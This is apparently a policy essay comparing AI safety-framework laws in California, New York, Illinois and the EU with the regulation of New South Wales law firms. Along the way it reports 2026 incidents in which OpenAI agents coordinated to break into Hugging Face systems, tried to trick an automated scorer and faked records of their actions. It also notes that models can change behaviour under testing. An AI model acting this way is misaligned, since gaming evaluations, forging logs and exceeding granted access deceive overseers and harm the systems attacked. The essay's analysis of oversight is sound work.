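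### Why a rise in reports may be good news

The number of incidents the public hears about is the number that happened, multiplied by the share somebody detects and by the share somebody then discloses. A safety law could change all three. In this invented example, a law halves the number of incidents but also makes companies better at finding them and more willing to publish them:

| Invented example | Before the law | After the law |
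|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 20 |
| Share detected | 25% | 80% |
| Share of those disclosed | 50% | 100% |
| Incidents the public hears about | 5 | 16 |

Reports have more than tripled while the world has become safer. They could also fall while the world became less safe. If a law punished companies for having incidents, they might look less hard for them or argue that borderline cases didn't count.

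Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, Forlini notes, the company extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations. Many of the cases it published in the autumn may have come to light only because it was monitoring more. The company also began to introduce a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

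For the same reason, we can't compare companies by their incident counts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is probably higher because it published more, and the absence of cases from other companies doesn't show that their models behaved well.

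The delays also distort the trend. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June. Things may have improved over the summer, but if it often takes three months to find an incident, a list from mid-October will be missing many from August and September. The most recent case happened on October 6, ten days before Forlini's article. An incident that recent can be on the list only if OpenAI found it almost at once, so it doesn't show that the company now finds everything quickly.

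Even with perfect detection, it isn't obvious what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, or one for each of the hundreds of agents that joined in. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems could be part of the same incident or a separate one. Complaints about lawyers are easier to count because each is a separate letter. The natural denominator for an incident rate is also missing. Parker and colleagues could compare complaints with the size of each firm, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many hours their agents work, and that number is surely growing fast.

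Public databases don't solve these problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies news articles about AI as incidents or hazards. Its entry for the summer's events, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is AI-generated. A monitor like this is useful for finding cases, but the number of entries would rise whenever journalists took more interest in AI.

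Common rules would help somewhat. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what an incident report should contain and what records a company should keep for investigators, including the agents' written reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. If the rules were voluntary, companies would still decide what to reveal. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the American transparency laws would not have covered the events on the wiki.

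### What outside investigators and staff can add

METR also took part in the only detailed outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

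The investigators also corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the models broke in. OpenAI had said on July 21 that they did it to steal the solutions to their test. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to trick the scorer. It also shows that an outside investigator can find things a company's first account may miss.

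But METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13, and could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and it states that the text notes any redaction important to its conclusions. A regulator would most want to know how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how extensive the damage was and how well OpenAI responded. All three were out of scope, according to a summary under the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

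METR's investigators are unusually frank that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. The Victorian regulator did not need an invitation from the lawyers it investigated, and half of its own cases ended in a misconduct finding.

Outsiders could instead give every new model the same set of tests each year. This would be more like the *Salmonella* tests in meat plants, and it would produce plenty of data, because the testers could run each test thousands of times. But a model, unlike a carcass, can change its behavior in response to being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face case spent days working out how the scorer would judge them and how to doctor the records of what they had done. METR found that they had successfully faked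 part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. A higher score on a safety test may therefore show only that a model has become better at taking the test.

Reports from staff, by contrast, can reveal things that no test does, because an engineer may have watched the agents misbehave. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) lists AI safety among the subjects that staff can report, and it forbids retaliation. Such reports normally stay within the company, though some information leaks. According to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, unnamed sources told Reuters in late July that OpenAI's review had found more escapes. A regulator should want tips like this, but it would learn little from counting them. The number would depend on how safe staff felt and how well they knew the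 rules, so a company with no whistleblowers could be excellent, or it could have frightened its staff into silence.

### How little three clean years would prove

Even with a complete, honest count of serious incidents, there might be too few to show whether a law was working.

Suppose all frontier developers together have one serious incident a year on average, and that incidents happen independently of one another. (This rate is only illustrative. By a loose enough definition, 2026 alone had far more than one.) If a new law does nothing, we should expect three incidents in three years, and the chance of none is e⁻³, or about 5%. If the law cuts the rate by two-thirds, as much as complaints fell at New South Wales firms, we should expect one incident in three years, and the chance of none is e⁻¹, or about 37%.

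| Serious incidents in three years | Chance if the law does nothing | Chance if the law cuts the rate by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 37% |
| One | 15% | 37% |
| Two | 22% | 18% |
| Three or more | 58% | 8% |

Three years without an incident would be fairly good evidence that the law works, because that result is about seven times as likely if it works as if it does nothing. But even with a law this effective, there would be a 63% chance of at least one incident in that time. We would learn almost nothing from two incidents, since that result is about equally likely either way.

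It is even harder to tell whether a law prevents the disasters that lawmakers worry about most. If developers would otherwise cause an average of one catastrophe every ten years, the chance of three years without one is 74% under a useless law and 90% under a law that cuts the rate by two-thirds. After three such years, politicians would be tempted to claim success whether or not the law had worked.

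The law firm study did not have this problem, because New South Wales firms drew hundreds of complaints a year. If a group of firms normally draws 300 (again an illustrative figure), the total will usually vary by chance between about 265 and 335. A fall to 100 could not plausibly be chance, though that alone would not show what caused it.

Waiting longer would help. Over ten years, there would be ten incidents on average under a useless law and three or four under an effective one. The chance of five or fewer would be about 7% under the useless law and 88% under the effective one, which is a decent test. But this assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed at one a year for a decade, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes so quickly.

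The alternative is to count smaller events, such as agents that bypass a restriction or use a password nobody gave them. These are much more common and may well be informative, since OpenAI's agents had been misusing the software server for two months before they attacked Hugging Face. In that respect they are the closest thing AI developers have to complaints. Unlike complaints, however, they would usually be visible only to the developer, so the count would be of little use unless somebody else could check the logs.

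## How laws make AI developers write and follow safety frameworks

The AI framework laws regulate developers' plans much more than their results, which makes sense because the results are hard to count. All of the laws require developers to write a safety framework and act on it. They differ on whether the framework must also be adequate, which is the most important difference for the comparison with law firms.

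### What a framework contains

A typical framework lists the severe risks the company worries about, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous. It then explains how the company will test whether a model has reached the threshold, which safeguards the company will add if it has, and who decides whether those safeguards are enough.

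OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, sets a "High" threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches it by removing an existing bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do this by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting useful security flaws, in both cases without human help. OpenAI must then reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing the model, such as by training it to refuse harmful requests and watching for misuse. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

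Suppose a new model breaks into seven of ten practice networks. OpenAI has to judge whether those networks were "reasonably well-defended", since a model that can only break into poorly defended networks has not reached the threshold. If the model has reached it, OpenAI adds safeguards, and perhaps outside testers get round them in two of fifty attempts. OpenAI then has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. The clause doesn't settle either question, so OpenAI decides both, even though it wants to sell the model.

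### From promises to law

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a draft that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks that set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No government could enforce these promises. California then made part of the practice compulsory with *SB 53* (2025). In the bill, the legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public.

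Both California and New York had considered stricter laws. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the Act's maximum penalties were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90% and brought the bill into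 line with California's law.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must deal with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

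The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting and assessing capability thresholds
3. applying safeguards when a model reaches them
4. reviewing those safeguards before release or extensive internal use
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering
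8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure staff follow the framework
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models

The word "approaches" is broad, so a developer that wrote "we use outside evaluators when we think they would be helpful" would probably have covered the fifth topic. The fourth topic mentions the "adequacy" of safeguards, but the developer judges whether they are adequate.

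In California, a developer must publish its framework on its website and review it at least once a year, but it does not need the state's approval or have to send the state a copy. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any role outside evaluators played. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

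New York copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten topics, which gives a regulator slightly more to check. The bigger change is a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which developers will fund. A large developer must register with this office before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, but it only has to list its owners and contacts, not get approval. The office can write rules and require developers to send in their frameworks. It could probably write rules that demand more information, but a rule about how much risk is acceptable would be open to challenge because the law itself doesn't limit risk.

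The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents and must publish the report within 30 days, with any secrets removed.

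The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. This would catch a company that ignored its framework, but not one that followed a weak framework, because the auditor has no outside minimum to measure the framework against.

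### Which incidents developers must report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers catastrophic harm, as well as theft or loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

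Most of the incidents of 2026 would not have counted under this definition, and even the attack on Hugging Face might not have. Nobody is known to have died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. A regulator could argue that the agents had misled OpenAI and that a test of hacking skill is not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. Both positions seem arguable, which is a problem because a company has to apply the rule to itself within days.

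California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. The New York and Illinois wording is better in a case like OpenAI's, where staff saw warning signs for weeks without connecting them, because a regulator could argue that the company already had the facts. All three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

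Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and mitigate that risk, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for providers. Even so, the European Commission expects these requirements to apply to only a small number of providers.

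These providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety chapter. Companies that sign the code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). In particular, the framework must address the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company must state in advance how much risk it would accept and why, and it may not release a model that exceeds that level. It sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office, which doesn't approve it beforehand but can object later.

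The code is optional. A provider may choose another way to show that it meets the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, get access to models and order recalls. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

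| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, if they sign the code |
| Start of this duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
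| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the 3% in the last row is $600 million, which is 600 times the most California can fine it for one violation.

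In December 2026, only California and the EU require developers to follow a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nonetheless argues that the three states have already created a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three.

### Federal law

Congress could still replace the state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. A White House executive order from late 2025 tried to discourage state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, as IAPP reports, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

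*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law. If the Senate draft passed, developers would have to meet an outside standard for the first time under American law. A bill that only overrode state laws would leave developers with less regulation than they have now.

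The federal government has sometimes intervened without a statute of this kind. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. This power is much stronger than any in the state laws, but developers can't plan around it if they don't know what standard officials will apply.

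### The five questions

| Question | New South Wales law firms | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals? | Parliament and the regulator, with ten objectives | Legislature, with ten topics | Legislature, with the same ten topics | Legislature, with the same ten topics | AI Act and code |
| Who writes the plan? | The firm | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
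| Who approves the plan? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though the AI Office receives it |
| Who checks it? | The firm's director; the regulator read the forms and audited a few firms | Nobody routinely | A state office, if it asks for the framework | An auditor the developer hires, every year | The AI Office |
| What happens on failure? | Guidance first; a director could lose the right to practise | Fine | Fine | Fine | Fine, restriction or recall |
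| Must the plan be adequate? | Yes, loosely | No | No | No | Yes, loosely |

On the first five questions, the AI laws look quite similar to the New South Wales scheme, and Illinois will check companies more thoroughly than New South Wales did. This is enough for the AI laws to count as management-based regulation.

The last row shows that the American laws lack the outside minimum that lawyers' professional duties set for a firm's systems in New South Wales. The ten topics are therefore easier to satisfy than the ten objectives, although the two lists look similar. A firm can fail to identify and resolve conflicts of interest early, but almost any developer can describe how it approaches capability thresholds.

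EU law is closer to the New South Wales model, because a developer must mitigate systemic risk whatever its framework contains. The standard is loose, since the developer proposes its own level of acceptable risk and nobody knows yet how a court would interpret "state-of-the-art". But the AI Office can tell a developer that its framework isn't good enough.

### Weakening a framework and then following it

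Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, unless expert testers have spent 100 hours trying and failing to break its safeguards. A new model could provide that much help, and the testers break its safeguards after 20 hours. The company expects to lose $200 million if it delays the release to fix them.

If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its own framework and California can fine it up to $1 million. But it could first replace the framework's 100-hour rule with a promise to apply "safeguards proportionate to the risk" on 2 March, then release the model on 3 March. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public might not learn of the change until 1 April. California could argue that the old version still applied on 3 March because it was the one on the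 company's website. The statute doesn't settle this, but the company can avoid the argument by publishing the new version before it releases the model.

The company still faces some limits. Its justification can't be misleading, and its report on the new model must summarise the risk assessment, so it can't easily hide that testers broke the safeguards. Its framework must also describe how it makes updates. The company did not have to promise there to give 60 days' notice before weakening the framework, but if it had, a sudden change would itself be a violation.

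In Coglianese and Lazer's model, *P₂* is the expected penalty for not carrying out a plan. Let *R* be the cost of rewriting the plan, mostly in criticism and lost trust. A developer with an inconvenient framework can keep to it, break it at a cost of *P₂*, or rewrite it at a cost of *R*. It will keep to the framework only if the delay costs less than both *P₂* and *R*, so the deterrent is the smaller of the two. Suppose breaking the law would cost the company in our example $500 million in fines and damage to its reputation, but rewriting its framework would cost only $20 million in bad publicity. The company would rewrite the framework and release the model, even if the fine were raised to $1 billion.

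The same logic affects what companies write in their frameworks. A precise promise is easier to break, and easier for a prosecutor to prove broken, than a vague one like "proportionate safeguards". So if a law punishes companies for breaking their frameworks but sets no minimum for what the frameworks must contain, the more careful company faces more legal risk than the careless one, and a good lawyer would advise vague wording.

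A New South Wales solicitor could not escape professional duties by loosening the firm's policy. If the director of the Sydney firm in the earlier example had promised to answer clients within one working day, the director could have changed the limit to three days without trouble. But if the director had changed it to six months, lawyers who took that long to answer would have broken their professional duties even though they had followed the firm's policy.

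In the EU, rewriting a safety framework wouldn't remove the company's duty to mitigate systemic risk either. The AI Office could ask why a safeguard that was necessary a month earlier no longer is. But it may not have the staff or the nerve to do so, since it would have to dispute the company's view of its own model.

How often developers have really weakened their frameworks is a separate question from whether the law allows it. The American laws clearly do.

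### Why Coglianese and Crum prefer a leash

The argument for letting developers write their own plans is that nobody else could write good ones. Coglianese and Crum make this argument by comparing guardrails with leashes. A guardrail keeps cars on a road, but only if somebody knows where the road goes, and AI has too many uses and changes too fast for that. A leash lets a dog explore while the person holding it protects passers-by.

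They argue that fixed rules need a fairly uniform and stable target, while AI systems differ in their purpose, internal design, training and data. The systems also cause quite different harms, and no single design rule would have prevented both of these: a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly, and a hiring tool that Amazon built recommended too many men because of the historical data it had learned from.

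Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they are meant to address. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a law that bans developers from using race as a variable. A model could still discriminate by relying on postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban might even stop a developer from checking for discrimination.

They would require companies to continually plan, act, check the results and correct the plan. Companies would have to look for possible failures, test their systems by attacking them, and keep records that a regulator or auditor could read. They think an outside reviewer might have suggested more testing at night before the Arizona crash.

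They don't think this is enough by itself, because somebody has to oversee the companies while the companies oversee their AI. They want stricter controls on more dangerous systems and on those that have caused trouble before, and suggest that this might include having a regulator approve the company's plan. They also accept some fixed rules. For example, the law could require a chatbot to give information about a crisis hotline when a user asks for help with self-harm.

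This is a strong case against fixed technical rules, but not against an adequacy standard. A law could require developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and still let them choose the tests, thresholds and safeguards. New South Wales took roughly this approach with law firms. The American AI laws have adopted the flexibility that Coglianese and Crum recommend but rather less of the oversight, and California more or less leaves developers to supervise themselves.

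### Whether the American laws are closer to disclosure

If a company can put almost anything in its plan, the law may only make it tell the public what it was going to do anyway. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) calls SB 53 a disclosure law in its title, and the California State Assembly analysis describes transparency as the bill's means of ensuring safety. ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is true of the three state laws but seems too strong for the EU's.

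Defenders of the laws can reply that a published plan is useful evidence. Before SB 53, a company that skipped its own safety tests had broken a promise, but it was often unclear whether anyone could do anything about it. Now the Attorney General can compare what the company did with what it wrote. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a test now knows that this may be illegal, and the law protects safety staff who report such violations.

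Published frameworks could also matter in ordinary lawsuits. All three state laws leave other legal duties in place, so a person harmed by a model might still sue for negligence. Courts often treat a company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care involves, though not as proof. A victim's lawyer could also compare frameworks, and if five developers required a certain safeguard and a sixth did not, the sixth would be pressed to explain why. Courts could then supply part of the adequacy standard that legislators left out.

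California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how this might work. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It contrasts the warning signs that OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed with the company's assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control.

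The evidence may also help legislators write better laws in future. Brookings presents SB 53 as a decision to start with structured transparency and build up evidence. From 2027, California must publish an annual anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. But the definition of an incident is so narrow that the first summaries may be nearly empty, and readers could mistake this for good news.

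So the laws do more than inform the public. But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, so they may expose an inadequate framework only after a catastrophe. And the more a precise framework would help a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer, the less a developer will want to write one.

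## What AI developers have done under their own frameworks

The American laws mostly hold developers to what they have written themselves, so the laws' effect depends largely on whether writing a framework changes how a company behaves. Fortney and Gordon asked law firm directors what they had changed after assessing their firms, but nobody appears to have run a similar survey of AI companies. The evidence comes instead from the frameworks, how companies have revised them, and what the companies did in 2026 when their models misbehaved.

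### What the frameworks promised

The most detailed assessment of the documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, such as whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Scores for each criterion range from 0% to 100%. A framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention a practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25% if it describes it partially with few details. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas that count equally towards the total.

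| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

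A median of 18% means that the typical framework does somewhat more than acknowledge good practice but doesn't partly describe it. The highest scores within reach are in governance, because a few companies describe sound arrangements that the others could copy. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median was zero. The lowest scores within reach are in risk analysis. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and hardly any committed to looking for unforeseen kinds of danger.

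One objection is that the criteria come from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which took decades to develop their safety practices. The researchers accept this and call their benchmark aspirational. But companies could improve a lot without inventing anything, which partly meets the objection. As the last row of the table shows, a company that copied the best performer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That figure is probably a little too high, because scoring involves judgement and taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores that were too high by mistake.

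A more serious problem is that the scores rate the text of the companies' frameworks, not how safe the companies are. A company could set its danger thresholds far too high and still score well, or behave better than its framework suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest but also had the most publicly known incidents in 2026, partly because they disclosed more than their rivals. In its favour, the assessment found, seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that companies' safeguards against losing control of a model were badly underdeveloped.

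SaferAI does not seem to have repeated the exercise. The nearest thing to an update is the July 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict action on AI. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover much more than frameworks. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so the grades are best read as the informed opinion of people who were already worried. The reviewers' most specific claim is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds.

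### How companies revised their frameworks

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a developer revising its framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place for a more capable model. In February 2026, a new version removed the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections. Futurism quotes the policy's explanation: "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic also argued that, if it paused, its own safety research would go out of date while rivals built more powerful models.

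Anthropic could have made this argument in 2023, when it first made the promise. One difference by 2026 was that no law requiring its rivals to pause had passed or seemed likely to.

The argument is stronger for some risks than for others. If a model would help terrorists make a weapon, and three rivals are about to sell models that would help just as much, one company's pause protects almost nobody. But a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment is dangerous whatever the rivals do, and stopping the test removes that danger. Anthropic could have dropped its promise for the first kind of risk and kept it for the second.

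*Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company another reason to loosen its commitments.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework already had a similar provision. It allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors in some way, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and this could lower standards across the industry. If each of three companies may relax its requirements when another does, one company's lapse could lead all three to do so without breaking any rules.

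It is harder to say whether Google DeepMind's framework has become stronger or weaker. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, and SaferAI's researchers found that it was the only company to address all four risk areas they looked for. They also found that the framework relied heavily on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". Because such phrases describe only what the company might do, it is hard to tell when it has changed its mind.

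xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went furthest. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework came out the next month without those thresholds.

Some of these changes may have been sensible. A company that wrote rules in 2023 for models that didn't exist yet was bound to get some wrong, and a plan that never changes is probably not being used. But companies often revise their frameworks without listing and justifying the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or just found a rule inconvenient.

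### A second document for the regulators

Both leading companies have also written a separate framework for legal purposes. Anthropic published its "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. SaferAI's researchers scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a "Frontier Governance Framework" to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

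The American laws give companies a reason to keep their enforceable promises vague. A company can put what the law requires in one document and its more ambitious promises in another. If the compliance framework is the one SB 53 refers to, Anthropic's promise to pause was probably not enforceable under that law when the company removed it.

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models the company has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get round human oversight. The Hugging Face attack came from research models that were being tested, so it is unclear how much of this process would have applied to them.

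A company can have innocent reasons for having two documents. Regulators want particular topics in a particular order, and engineers need something they can work from. A company may also be more willing to set demanding internal goals if it can't be fined for missing them.

### What the critics say, and the replies

ARI concludes that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around" its own commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this. It takes this as evidence that developers cannot be the only ones to set the rules. The revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly support the first conclusion, but ARI is campaigning for federal standards and gives little weight to the possibility that a commitment was a mistake.

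The harshest public criticism, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and raced to build AI that improves itself.

The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which gained more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories disagree about almost everything else to do with AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Another signatory, Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, is a founder of the "e/acc" movement, which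 wants AI to advance as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading without agreeing on how careful the company should be. A few signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival company xAI, also have a commercial interest.

"Quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic published its new policy and gave reasons for it. The company also came first in both assessments above, so if it is unsafe, its competitors are presumably worse. But it scored 34% in one and a C+ in the other, so it could still be unsafe, and the signatories complain that it exploits the comparison with its competitors.

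Anthropic said in August that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It added that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. This was a bold claim, since the company had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

The criticism doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that its share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's *R*, the cost of rewriting an inconvenient framework, was evidently too low to deter investors.

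### Why OpenAI paused in August

Companies have also acted on their frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. No accident or regulator had forced it to. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, which makes the example imperfect.

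The most expensive changes came in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Its reasons were the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, one level above "High".

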